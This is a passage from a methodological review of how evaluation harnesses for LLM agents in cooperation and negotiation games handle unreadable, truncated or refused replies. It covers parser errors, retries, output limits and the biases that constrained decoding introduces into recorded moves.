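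*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* is closer to the setup that Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct, because its harness records a defection after three failed attempts. The paper's researchers allowed no more than 2% of these defaults in each collection run. They confirmed there were none for one of the five models. For the other four, only the 2% ceiling is known because the researchers hadn't kept logs of individual attempts.

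They correctly argue that the fallback can't have created the cooperation they observed, but it could still have affected their comparisons between conditions. Each model played against itself. Two strict tit-for-tat players with a 2% failure rate would have an average cooperation rate of about 0.90 over ten rounds instead of 1.00, though the effect on real models was probably smaller.

A low failure count also doesn't show that the parser read the successful replies correctly. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), a study of how models choose between options, checked its parser against an independent rule. In 17.1% of the replies the rule could settle, the parser had recorded an option the model had rejected. In one case the model began its reply with option E and then ruled out option A, but the parser recorded A. None of these replies would have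 appeared in a failure count. The parser also recognised only four answer letters in a part of the study that offered six, and widening the range made 134 of 155 unreadable replies readable.

The nearest parallel to the Kimi K2 case is *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), which tested whether six newer commercial models would support an emotional user's premature decision. In the first round of data collection, Gemini Pro used up its tokens on reasoning and returned fragments with a median length of 46 characters, GPT-5.5 returned empty replies, and a 700-token limit cut four models off in mid-sentence. Two of the strongest models looked resistant to emotional pressure, but both proved vulnerable after the researchers changed the settings and collected the affected conversations again. The failures had made these models look better, unlike those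 in the prisoner's dilemma, which made Kimi K2 look worse.

Collecting the replies again gives stronger evidence than masking the bad ones because it shows what the models do when they can finish their replies, whereas masking only removes moves. Kimi K2's 422 non-empty replies in the prisoner's dilemma came mostly from the early rounds, when the history was short and there had been less to retaliate against, so they are a poor guide to what the model would have done in round 12.

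*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. In its experiments, groups of agents repeatedly revise an estimate after seeing their neighbours' estimates. When an agent's reply keeps failing, the harness repeats the agent's last estimate, which makes the agent look stubborn. In one trial, 37.9% of the estimates were such repeats. The researchers left the repeats out of their main statistics for the agent concerned, but its neighbours had already seen and responded to them. Putting the repeats back changed none of the main classifications for that task, but the researchers caution that this check describes only the failures they observed and can't show what successful replies would have contained.

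Reading the raw text can also confirm that a model meant to be uncooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts from agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. Some models deliberately held back information to gain leverage, and OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini also performed poorly, but only 0.3% of its thoughts showed that kind of intent, and the researchers attribute its failures to incompetence.

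## When is a recorded breakdown in negotiation a reading error?

In a free-form negotiation, a harness has to recognise an offer, recognise that the other side accepted it, and work out which terms the acceptance covers, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it only has to find one of two words. If any of these steps fails and the deadline passes, the harness records "no deal". If it read 97% of final offers correctly and, independently, 97% of acceptances, it would find only about 94% of the agreements the agents reached and count the rest as breakdowns.

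*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) includes reference code in which two agents take up to eight turns each, with a limit of 300 tokens per message. After every message, the program checks for an acceptance and, if it finds one, tries to read the terms from the previous message. If it never finds an acceptance, or can't read the terms, it scores the negotiation as a failure with zero efficiency. Two agents could therefore reach an agreement that the program detects but still records as a breakdown because of how one of them wrote the numbers.

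### What "no deal" can hide

| What happened | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| An agent deliberately walked away | An explicit rejection or exit message |
| The agents were still bargaining when the rounds ran out | Legal offers up to the last turn, with no acceptance |
| The agents agreed in words the parser didn't expect | Matching terms in both agents' messages |
| The last offer was malformed or illegal | The raw text and the rule it broke |
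| A request timed out or the service failed | An error code, or no text at all |
| No price could have satisfied both sides | The agents' private limits |

Many studies report only the total rate of breakdowns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models bargain over a car with ten contract terms, and reported a single no-deal percentage for each condition. When both agents knew each other's preferences, 13% of 100 negotiations ended without a deal. That rose to 20% when they also had to write out a trade plan before each offer. The plan may have made them worse bargainers, but it also made their replies longer, which could have led to more truncated or malformed offers. The percentage alone isn't enough to separate these explanations, and with 100 negotiations per condition the difference could also be chance. The researchers averaged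 the agents' gains in this experiment over completed deals only, so the breakdowns don't enter those averages as zeros.

The same harness could also make an agent appear to concede. If an agent leaves a term out of its structured offer, the harness fills it in from the other side's last offer. The prompt warns the agents about this. But if a model argued for a lower price in its message and left the price out of its JSON, the harness would record the other side's price.

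*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) shows how a technical failure can be mistaken for a refusal to agree. In its simulated freight market, shippers and carriers negotiate prices, and a matching step then pairs them up. An illegal offer forfeits the negotiation, just as an explicit rejection would. DeepSeek-R1 70B ended up with a partner on only one of 40 days in each role. Its requests took about 92 seconds on average, against a time limit of 90, on a workstation whose graphics card couldn't hold the whole model. Without those timings, the model would look like a very stubborn negotiator. The researchers describe the result as a limitation of their setup and don't attribute it to the model family.

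An agent without a partner scores zero for the day, which helped DeepSeek-R1 70B as a carrier but hurt it as a shipper. In the carrier role, a rival rule-based program lost about $61 a day by agreeing to prices that were too low. DeepSeek-R1 70B beat it by a statistically significant margin, mainly because the model almost never closed a deal. In the shipper role, the rule-based program earned more than $1,100 a day, while DeepSeek-R1 70B earned less than $4.

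A smaller version of the same model lost a negotiation while trying to accept an offer. It sent "accept" with a price of $3,022.19 three times in a row. The rules required an empty price field for acceptances, so the harness rejected all three messages and recorded a forfeit. The model made a formatting error, but the forfeit may also have prevented a real agreement. If the carrier had just asked for $3,022.19, and the shipper's limit allowed that price, both sides wanted the same deal. Nobody can check this, because the log kept the language model's moves but not the carrier's offers.

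### An audit of thirty negotiations

Albayaydh and Zhao checked some of the breakdowns they recorded by reading them. Their agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, one agent values A twice as much as B, and the other has the opposite preference. The best outcome gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% efficiency.

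In the unstructured condition, the agents talked, and the parser looked for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own and for terms in the form "X units of A". It found 27 agreements in 30 negotiations with Llama 3.1 8B (90%). The researchers then read the three recorded failures in full.

In one recorded breakdown, an agent called 60 units of A and 40 of B "the agreed-upon allocation" but never wrote ACCEPT. In another, the agent wrote ACCEPT, but on the same line as the terms. Albayaydh and Zhao count both as real agreements, which raises the success rate to 29 out of 30 (about 97%).

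The third case is ambiguous. The agent added ACCEPT to a counter-proposal and gave the terms as a "62/38 split", which the parser couldn't read. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this to the model's confusion, made worse by the parser, and leave it as a failure.

The audit covered only the recorded failures, so it could raise the success rate but never lower it. Some of the 27 recorded agreements may have been false. If the agent in the ambiguous case had put ACCEPT on its own line, the reference code would have recorded a deal on the other side's previous terms, even though the agent was trying to change them.

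The audit also weakened one of the study's main comparisons. In the structured conditions, agents send offers and acceptances as JSON, and all of those negotiations succeeded. An earlier unstructured run, with a buggier parser, had a 70% success rate, so structure seemed to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points. The new unstructured run reduced the gap to 10 points, and reading the failed negotiations reduced it to about 3, or one negotiation in 30. The two unstructured runs consist of different conversations, so chance may explain part of the rise from 70% to 90%. Structure also made the messages easier to parse, so the original gap was partly due to parser errors.

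The same problem affects the efficiency figures. Averaged over all negotiations, efficiency was 0.678 without structure and 0.758 with it. Among recorded agreements, the figures were 0.753 and 0.758. Almost all of the apparent gain therefore came from three negotiations scored as zero, two of which had ended in agreements the parser missed. The researchers couldn't correct those two scores because they hadn't logged which version of the task each pair was playing. Structure may still help some models. With Llama 4 Scout, efficiency among recorded agreements rose from 0.761 to 0.835.

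Thirty negotiations are too few for a precise estimate. Even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 89%, using a standard 95% interval. Two parser misses among three failures are weak evidence of how common such misses are elsewhere. Both models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may follow the required wording more reliably.

In another task, three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that a strict JSON format and a task too hard for the model caused the failures, but they had no transcripts and inferred this from their code. Nobody can now tell how many of the 23 breakdowns were real disagreements.

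### A coordination failure that isn't a parsing artefact

Some recorded breakdowns remain after researchers account for reading errors. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy resources from a shared pool for their private projects. In each round, the agents could send up to five messages each before separately submitting their purchases as JSON. If their combined demand for any resource exceeded the supply, the round was void and both scored zero. Over 720 games of four rounds, 15.7% of rounds ended this way, although each model could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone with full information.

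An appendix gives the error count for a larger set of 950 games, which includes some exploratory models. The harness logged 496 error events, and 29.4% of games had at least one. A game involves eight purchases and up to 40 messages, and one bad reply is enough to count it in that share, so the error rate per reply is lower.

Most of the errors had no lasting effect. In 436 cases, the reply was invalid or badly formatted, and the harness could prompt the agent again up to three times. In 20 rounds, the harness got no valid purchase and entered zero by default. All 20 involved Qwen 3.6 Plus, an exploratory model that kept exceeding its rate limit, and Yao and colleagues excluded those rounds from every analysis. The three models behind the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, produced a valid purchase in every round within the retry limit.

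The main finding therefore includes no default actions. Even if it had included some, they couldn't have caused the void rounds, because an agent that buys nothing can't push demand above supply. Default purchases of zero would have lowered the scores and made void rounds rarer.

The pattern of failures also doesn't fit a parsing problem. When the agents' goals conflicted most, 24.7% of rounds were void, compared with 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible, although the reply format was the same. Sonnet and Qwen 3.5 Flash had nearly identical error rates, at 0.071 and 0.073 per round. Yet with compatible goals, 16.3% of rounds between Qwen agents were void, compared with 6.3% between Sonnet agents.

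The transcripts show that agents often settled on a division in conversation and then submitted something else. A language model used as a judge found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of void rounds, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the division worked out a new one without referring to its proposal. In others, after its partner had accepted, it switched to a purchase that gave it a higher payoff. The first pattern looks like miscoordination, and the second looks more like deliberate conflict. Yao and colleagues leave separating the two to future work, but readable replies at least make it possible.

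### Outcome codes and typed messages

Separate outcome codes make some of these distinctions visible in the results. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) studied whether agents from different organisations save money by bargaining in a compressed notation. The harness records an agreement only if both sides accept, and it records a declared impasse separately from a negotiation that runs out of turns. The prompt gives the agents set words for accepting, declaring an impasse and confirming one.

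When GPT-5.4 nano bargained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the deal rate was about 1% in English and zero in a compressed notation that Lee supplied. The deal rate alone therefore shows very little, but the codes show a large change in how the negotiations failed. In English, 55% ended in impasse and 44% ran out of turns, compared with 82% and 18% in the compressed notation.

Lee could also tell whether an impasse was a mistake, because the harness checks all 1,440 possible contracts against both sides' limits. If no contract satisfies both, walking away is correct. When an acceptable contract existed, the agents still reached an impasse in 51% of English negotiations and 81% of compressed ones. Badly formed messages can't explain most of the compressed impasses, because each agent followed the notation at least 90% of the time in 109 of the 112 compressed negotiations, and 89 of those 109 still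 ended in impasse. The agents may have followed the notation without understanding each other, but Lee doesn't identify the cause.

*TERMS-Bench* also separates negotiations where a deal is possible from those where it isn't, and counts rule violations in a measure of their own. For the first group, it splits the overall result into two factors:

share of available gain captured = agreement rate × average share captured when there is a deal.

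A missed agreement lowers the first factor, and poor bargaining over the price lowers the second. Albayaydh and Zhao's figures for Llama 3.1 8B follow the same rule (0.90 × 0.753 = 0.678), so the parser's mistakes could be mistaken for inefficient bargaining.

Typed messages leave the parser less to interpret. In Albayaydh and Zhao's structured protocol, an agent sends an offer, an acceptance or an exit. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, which would have settled the ambiguous "62/38" case, and an exit must include a reason code. *LLM-X* (2026), a message exchange for personal AI agents, adds delivery receipts to typed offers, acceptances and rejections, and resends a message if the receipt doesn't arrive. Receipts let researchers distinguish a lost message from one the agent received but chose not to answer.

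Strict types can also create breakdowns, as the three rejected acceptances in the freight market show. A harness could reasonably accept a redundant price if it matches the current offer, and ask again if it doesn't. The harness has to store both sides' offers to apply that rule or to check it later.

Recorded breakdowns are often few enough to read in full. Albayaydh and Zhao, for example, had only three. A reader should also check a sample of recorded deals to confirm that both agents accepted the same terms in each.

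## Do retries and larger output limits solve the problem?

Retrying often produces a usable move. If the harness recovers the move before the next round starts, it keeps a false defection out of the history, so no partner retaliates for it. A correction made after the run can't do this. But each kind of retry fixes only some causes of failure, and several can change which move the model chooses.

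| What the harness does | Failures it can fix | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same prompt again | Service errors, occasional formatting slips | Favours whichever moves the model tends to state readably |
| Adds a reminder of the format | Missing or wrong structure | May push a model that was declining into picking a move |
| Feeds back the specific error | Illegal moves, wrong field names | The model may take the error as a sign that its choice was wrong |
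| Raises the output limit | Truncation | Very little if the new limit covers every reply, more if it covers only retries |
| Has a second model extract the move | Parser misses | Nothing in the original choice, but the second model may report a move the first never made |

A reminder is enough when the model has mixed up two formats. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, some models replied to a request for a move with the JSON meant for the earlier message stage, so the harness asks again and restates the right format. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark about proposed changes to a library of formal mathematics, retries up to twice, each time showing the model its invalid reply and the validation error. Showing the earlier reply probably helps the model keep its original choice while it corrects the format. In a game, the retry message should list all the legal moves and favour none of them.

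A second model that extracts the move from the first model's reply can't recover anything from an empty reply. It also needs the option of answering "no move", or it will have to invent one when the first model refused or never chose one.

### Resampling draws from the readable replies

Suppose a model facing a particular prompt would cooperate with probability q if every reply were readable. Its cooperative replies are readable with probability a and its defecting replies with probability b. One request then gives a readable reply with probability

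S = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

If the harness repeats the request until it can read the answer, and the attempts are independent, the recorded cooperation rate is

q·a × [1 + (1 − S) + (1 − S)² + …] = q·a / S.

This is the cooperation rate among readable replies, the same rate a researcher gets by excluding failures. It equals q only if a = b or the model always makes the same choice. Retries therefore have the same bias as exclusion when failure depends on the intended move.

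For example, let q be 0.60, a be 0.9 and b be 0.5, perhaps because the model reasons for longer before it defects. The first request fails 26% of the time. Three retries reduce the share of unreadable moves to less than 0.5%, but the recorded cooperation rate is 0.73 with or without retries.

The retries also make the worst-case bounds misleading. Bounds based on first attempts run from 0.54 to 0.80 and contain the true rate of 0.60. If the researcher counts only the moves still missing after the retries, the bounds narrow to a range of about 0.726 to 0.731, far above the true rate.

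Retries improve on simple exclusion when some situations produce more failures than others. In the earlier example, half the replies after a partner's defection ran out of tokens. Retrying until every round had a valid reply would give the correct 0.60 instead of 0.70, because each situation would keep its full weight. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gets the same benefit by collecting a fixed number of valid replies for every version of a prompt. It redraws invalid replies, up to a total of 1.25 times that number, and accepts a setting only if at least 95% of an initial block was valid.

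The trigger for a retry matters because retrying after refusals can hide how often a model refuses. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 70% of the realistic gambles about AI systems described earlier. If the harness retried after each refusal and the attempts were independent, three retries would cut the apparent refusal rate to 24%, and the recorded choices would come only from attempts in which the model did not refuse.

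### Why truncated replies need a larger limit

A 20% truncation rate could mean that every prompt has a one-in-five chance of being cut off on each attempt. Three retries would then leave only 0.16% of moves unread. It could also mean that a fifth of the prompts always need more tokens than the limit allows, in which case retries would recover none of those moves. Reasoning length depends heavily on the problem, so the second case is often closer to the truth.

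Retries would have helped Kimi K2 Thinking little, even under the favourable assumption that attempts are independent. At least 91% of its replies in the last five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma were empty. With three more attempts at a 1,024-token limit, more than two thirds of those moves would still have been empty, and any successful replies would have come from unusually short reasoning.

Foster shows that a larger limit can nearly eliminate truncation. The study uses matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8 27B ran out in 285 of 3,024 replies. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, 7 of 8,648 replies were truncated. Nearly all of the 285 were in games where one prize was four or eight times the base amount, so excluding them would have removed data mainly from the conditions that best test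 the theory.

A larger output limit doesn't fix formatting errors. When Foster gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning access to a random-number tool, only 85.5% of its first 3,024 decisions were valid. Foster restarted the run with double the output limit and a parser that recognised tool requests written in bold or code style. In the new run, only 2 of 13,283 replies were truncated, but 309 still had the wrong format.

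It also matters whether the larger limit applies to all replies or only to retries. Suppose the failures in the example above were all truncations. If the harness raises the limit only after a truncation, and every retry then finishes, the recorded cooperation rate is

0.54 + 0.26 × 0.60 ≈ 0.70.

That is still too high, because each retry samples a new reply that may be short, so long replies remain under-represented. Using the larger limit from the start gives the correct 0.60. In principle, continuing the truncated reply from where it stopped would also avoid the bias. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), a framework for building benchmarks, does this once where the provider supports it safely, and records that the reply was truncated.

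Some harnesses try to avoid another request by reading a move from the truncated reply. In a game where players may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units, a reply might break off after "If I contributed 0, the pool would reach only 118". A parser that takes the last legal amount would record a contribution of zero, even though the text seems to be part of an argument against contributing zero.

Deleting the unfinished reasoning first is safer, but the parser can still misread what remains. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* deletes it and then takes the first standalone "A" or "B" in the text, so "A cautious player would choose B" would be parsed as a choice of A. If there is no standalone "A" or "B", the harness records B and logs an error without asking the model again.

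### A protocol with no unreadable replies

For *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which a missing contribution could make a whole group lose its savings. Each group has six players, who start with 40 units apiece. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units towards a group target of 120. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses all their savings with a probability that the researchers vary from 0 to 1.

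In almost all groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players, every player contributed 2 in every round, for a total of exactly 120. If 1% of their replies had failed and the harness had entered zeros, about 45% of those games would have had at least one missing contribution, and those groups would have missed the target unless another player made up the shortfall.

The prompt requires the decision on a final line that starts with "CONTRIBUTION:", and the parser reads the last such line. If there isn't one, it takes the last legal amount in the reply. If the reply names no legal amount or reaches the output limit of 3,000 tokens, the harness retries up to three times, using a new random seed each time. After a truncated reply, it also multiplies the limit by four, up to 8,000 tokens. The harness never reads a move from a truncated reply, even if the text contains a legal amount.

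Across 187,000 decisions by five models, no reply remained unreadable. Two replies from Grok 4.20 lacked the final line, so the parser used its fallback rule. Huynh and colleagues checked that both games had passed the target by a larger margin than one move could change, so a misreading couldn't have affected either outcome.

The count of zero was taken after retries, so it doesn't show how often first attempts failed. The outputs were also fairly easy for the harness to handle, because the prompt asked only for the decision and the versions of Qwen and Grok in the study don't produce long reasoning. A study of models that produce thousands of tokens of reasoning would be a much harder test of the protocol.

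### Sixty attempts or four

The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* retries empty replies, missing fields, unknown action names and invalid amounts. After 60 attempts without a valid reply, it stops with an error instead of using a default move. It does use a default for readable but illegal actions, which is a call if legal and a fold otherwise. The default is usually close to the model's chosen action, since an illegal raise becomes a call.

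The simulator stores every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once needed 55 retries, with missing-action errors, before it folded a weak hand. The fold was sensible, but without the log it would look like any other fold. In another hand, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "raises" instead of "raise" and had to choose again. A slightly more tolerant parser could have accepted its first answer.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) has models try to discover a hidden rule, such as "they are animals", by proposing sets of three items and learning whether each set fits. When a proposal isn't valid JSON, the harness asks for strict JSON and allows up to three retries. Failed attempts don't count toward the model's 20 turns. With these retries, all 12 models completed every game.

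The harness also sets reasoning effort to low on retries to save time, whereas reasoning models normally play at medium effort. This difference could matter a lot in a study of cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, cooperated in 96% of one-round public goods games without step-by-step reasoning and in 33% with 15 reasoning steps. If a tenth of the moves in the 15-step condition had come from retries without reasoning, the recorded rate would have risen from 33% to about 39%.

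### An order of steps

For a repeated game, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Test every model in every condition, including late rounds with long histories, and set an output limit that almost no reply reaches. If too many replies are truncated, raise the limit and rerun the whole block. Foster's 95% threshold suits one-round games, but a repeated game needs a stricter one because false defections provoke real ones.
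2. After a service error, wait and send the identical request. These retries should have their own allowance. Yao and colleagues allow up to ten for rate limits, with waits of up to two minutes, and three for malformed replies.
3. After a truncation, discard the fragment and ask again with a larger limit and the same reasoning setting.
4. If a reply is complete but the parser can't read it, try a more tolerant parser or a second model before asking the player again. If that fails, send a neutral reminder of the format. For an illegal move, name the rule it broke.
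5. Accept every legal move and record every readable refusal, however surprising.
6. After a fixed number of attempts, mark the move as missing and stop the episode, or use a default action with a visible label.

The retried player must not learn what the others chose in that round, or the game is no longer simultaneous. The harness should store every attempt, with its text, settings and reason for failure. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, can rerun failed samples and keeps the original errors. *Handling Errors*, a page in its documentation, warns about distribution shift when using this feature.

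The rules also have to be the same for every model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reran malformed outputs from some models "typically at least three times and sometimes more". If two models each fail half the time, the one given three attempts produces a usable reply in 87.5% of cases, and the one given six does so in 98.4%. *ReplaySCM* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, stopped rerunning a problem once it had a valid response but kept no uniform count of attempts, so its final data can't show whether some models needed more attempts than others.

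*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of safety refusals in medical conversations, sets a stricter rule. It allows retries only for technical failures defined in advance, never because of what a reply contains. Without that rule, a researcher who expects cooperation might rerun defections that look like mistakes and leave cooperative moves alone.

### Cost and hidden unreliability

With a failure rate f and up to three retries, the average number of requests per move is 1 + f + f² + f³ if failures are independent. This is 1.05 at a 5% failure rate and about 2.9 at Kimi K2's 78%. Truncated replies waste the most tokens because each one uses the full limit. Four failed attempts at 1,024 tokens use 4,096 output tokens without producing a move. A single attempt with a limit of 4,096 uses no more output tokens and might finish. The total cost need not be large. Bertolazzi and colleagues spent about $150 on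 all their experiments, including 1,200 games.

Time can be a bigger constraint. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, reran 244 tests that had exceeded 15 minutes, with a two-hour limit for each, but only 55 finished. Counting those 55 as failures would have changed the main result by 0.22 percentage points, so the longer limit made little difference to the conclusion.

A more serious objection is that retries hide unreliability that would matter in practice. At a live poker table, a player who needs 56 attempts to fold would probably run out of time. An agent bargaining against a deadline may get only one chance to send a valid offer. *FALSIFYBENCH* doesn't count failed attempts as turns, so its success rates don't reflect this unreliability.

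A test of how an agent will perform in a particular service should copy that service's retry rule and deadline. Many services would retry a failed output. A study of an agent's dispositions needs completed choices, and retries with a large enough output limit produce more of them. If the harness kept the failed attempts, the share of first attempts that succeeded gives a separate measure of reliability.

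## Does constrained decoding remove failures or hide them?

Unlike a retry, which deals with an unreadable reply after the model has written it, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. Finished replies are then almost always readable. But the method can also turn a refusal into a defection, and the log would then show a legal move and no sign of the refusal.

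### From schema to move

The researcher starts with a schema, such as one that requires a JSON object with a single field, "move", whose value is either "cooperate" or "defect". The decoding software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every legal reply, and then repeats four steps for each token.

1. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. A program called an incremental parser, which tracks how much of the grammar the reply has covered, finds the tokens that could still lead to a legal reply.
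3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that constrained decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities, which at the time ruled out services such as OpenAI's. The main providers have since added support for schemas to their services, called "structured outputs".

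Suppose a harness accepts only one word, "cooperate" or "defect". The model gives a probability of 0.60 to tokens that start a refusal, 0.10 to "cooperate" and 0.30 to "defect". The mask removes the refusal tokens, which leaves Z = 0.40. Dividing by 0.40 gives 0.25 for "cooperate" and 0.75 for "defect", so the model defects 75% of the time, compared with 30% without the mask.

| How the harness handles the refusals | Recorded cooperation rate | Sign of the refusals |
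|---|---|---|
| Records each one as a defection | 0.10 | 60% failed replies, if the harness logs them |
| Leaves them out | 0.25 | 60% failed replies |
| Retries until the model picks a move | 0.25 | Failed attempts, if the harness stores them |
| Blocks them with a mask | 0.25 | None |

Masking gives the same cooperation rate here as excluding the refusals, 0.25, but it keeps readers from seeing how uncertain that rate is. When the refusals are excluded, 60% of replies are missing and the worst-case bounds run from 0.10 to 0.70, so readers have little reason to trust the 0.25. With the mask, the valid share is 100% and both bounds equal 0.25.

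In practice, the blocked 0.60 might include sentences such as "I'll cooperate", which state a legal move in the wrong form. If the model tends to explain itself before cooperating but defects in one word, the mask will raise the defection rate. A JSON schema also forces the model to write an opening brace and the field name before the move. The model might never have written that text on its own, and having to continue from it may change its one-to-three preference between the two moves.

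A harness that runs an open-weight model can keep evidence of refusals by logging Z at every step. With the one-word format, the log would show a Z of 0.40 next to the move. With JSON, the low value would probably appear at the opening brace.

### When the mask changes the choice

Masking can also distort the choice between legal moves. Suppose a player must divide a sum of money, and the only legal replies are "give half" and "keep all". The model starts with "give" or "keep" equally often, and after either word it writes "half" 90% of the time and "all" 10% of the time.

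| Reply | Model's own probability | Share of legal replies | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "give half" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "keep half" | 0.45 | Illegal | 0 |
| "keep all" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "give all" | 0.05 | Illegal | 0 |

Both "give" and "keep" can start a legal reply, so the mask allows both. Once the model has written "keep", it can only finish with "all". Without the mask, the model would choose an even split 90% of the time, but the harness records it as keeping everything in half of its replies.

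Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, analyse this problem. To match the model's own distribution over legal replies, the software would have to choose each token with a probability proportional to

P(token | text so far) × c,

where c is the probability that the model, left alone, would go on to finish a legal reply after that token. Masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever a legal ending exists, however unlikely it is. In the example, c is 0.9 after "give" and 0.1 after "keep".

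Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. If a model finds every digit equally likely, each of the 17 legal strings should have a probability of 1/17. But masking produces 00000 half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the grammar then forces the remaining digits to be 0. Park and colleagues also tried the grammar on Mixtral, now an old model, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Mixtral followed the instruction about 90% of the time without constraints and only 30% with them.

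Sampling without constraints until a reply is legal, which is the same as retrying with an unchanged prompt, gives the correct distribution but is slow if legal replies are rare. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns from each sample how much probability leads to illegal endings and corrects later samples accordingly. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model in advance to estimate the correction. Across their test grammars, this method brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Park and colleagues' algorithm ran up to 20 times slower than masking.

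In most games, a simpler solution is to give moves short labels that differ from the first token. This should avoid most of the distortion, which disappears if each move, once begun, is equally likely to end legally. None of these corrections recovers refusals, though, because they are designed to reproduce the model's distribution over *legal* replies, which is still 75% defection in the refusal example.

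### Do format limits harm reasoning?

A required format could also affect a move indirectly, by making the model reason less or worse before it chooses. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests whose questions have correct answers.

The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free answers with answers in required formats. Strict formats tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where a fixed list of options prevents some errors. When models answered freely first and then converted the answer, most scored about the same as with free answers. The software company dottxt published a reply that year. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply as blaming the drop on unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained settings.

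Later tests separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, which those comparisons could mix up. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models problems in maths, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already had it without the mask.

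Three of the four commercial models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with remarks about how to proceed instead of a solution. It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON. A model that works well in a harness with a common format may therefore fail with an unusual one.

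Nguyen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about constrained decoding. They tested eleven open-weight models with and without it, keeping the prompt and required format the same, and found that it matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The biggest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters.

The two studies score failures differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if their software couldn't extract it, so the mask could raise scores by making answers easier to extract. Lee and colleagues searched misformatted replies for the answer or, for maths, had another model judge them. In their tests, the mask raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

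Other results are mixed. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) had a model review its own answers in a required structure, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may fill a valid schema with a wrong answer because the format takes up more of their capacity. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), however, cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. For recent large models and simple JSON, the loss of accuracy is probably small.

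Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. If the model's reasoning is fixed and the correct answer is legal, the probability of that answer changes from P to

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where each Z is the sum from step 4 above, taken at one of the answer's T tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same.

This proof applies to every legal answer, right or wrong, so it offers little reassurance about games. It explains why "cooperate" rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and "defect" from 0.30 to 0.75 in the refusal example. On a maths test, shifting probability from unreadable answers to readable ones can only help, because unreadable answers score zero. But a study of cooperation has no correct answer, and the replies the mask removes may be evidence about the model. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Structured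 outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, which promises that there is no "impact to model performance".

### Reasoning before the move

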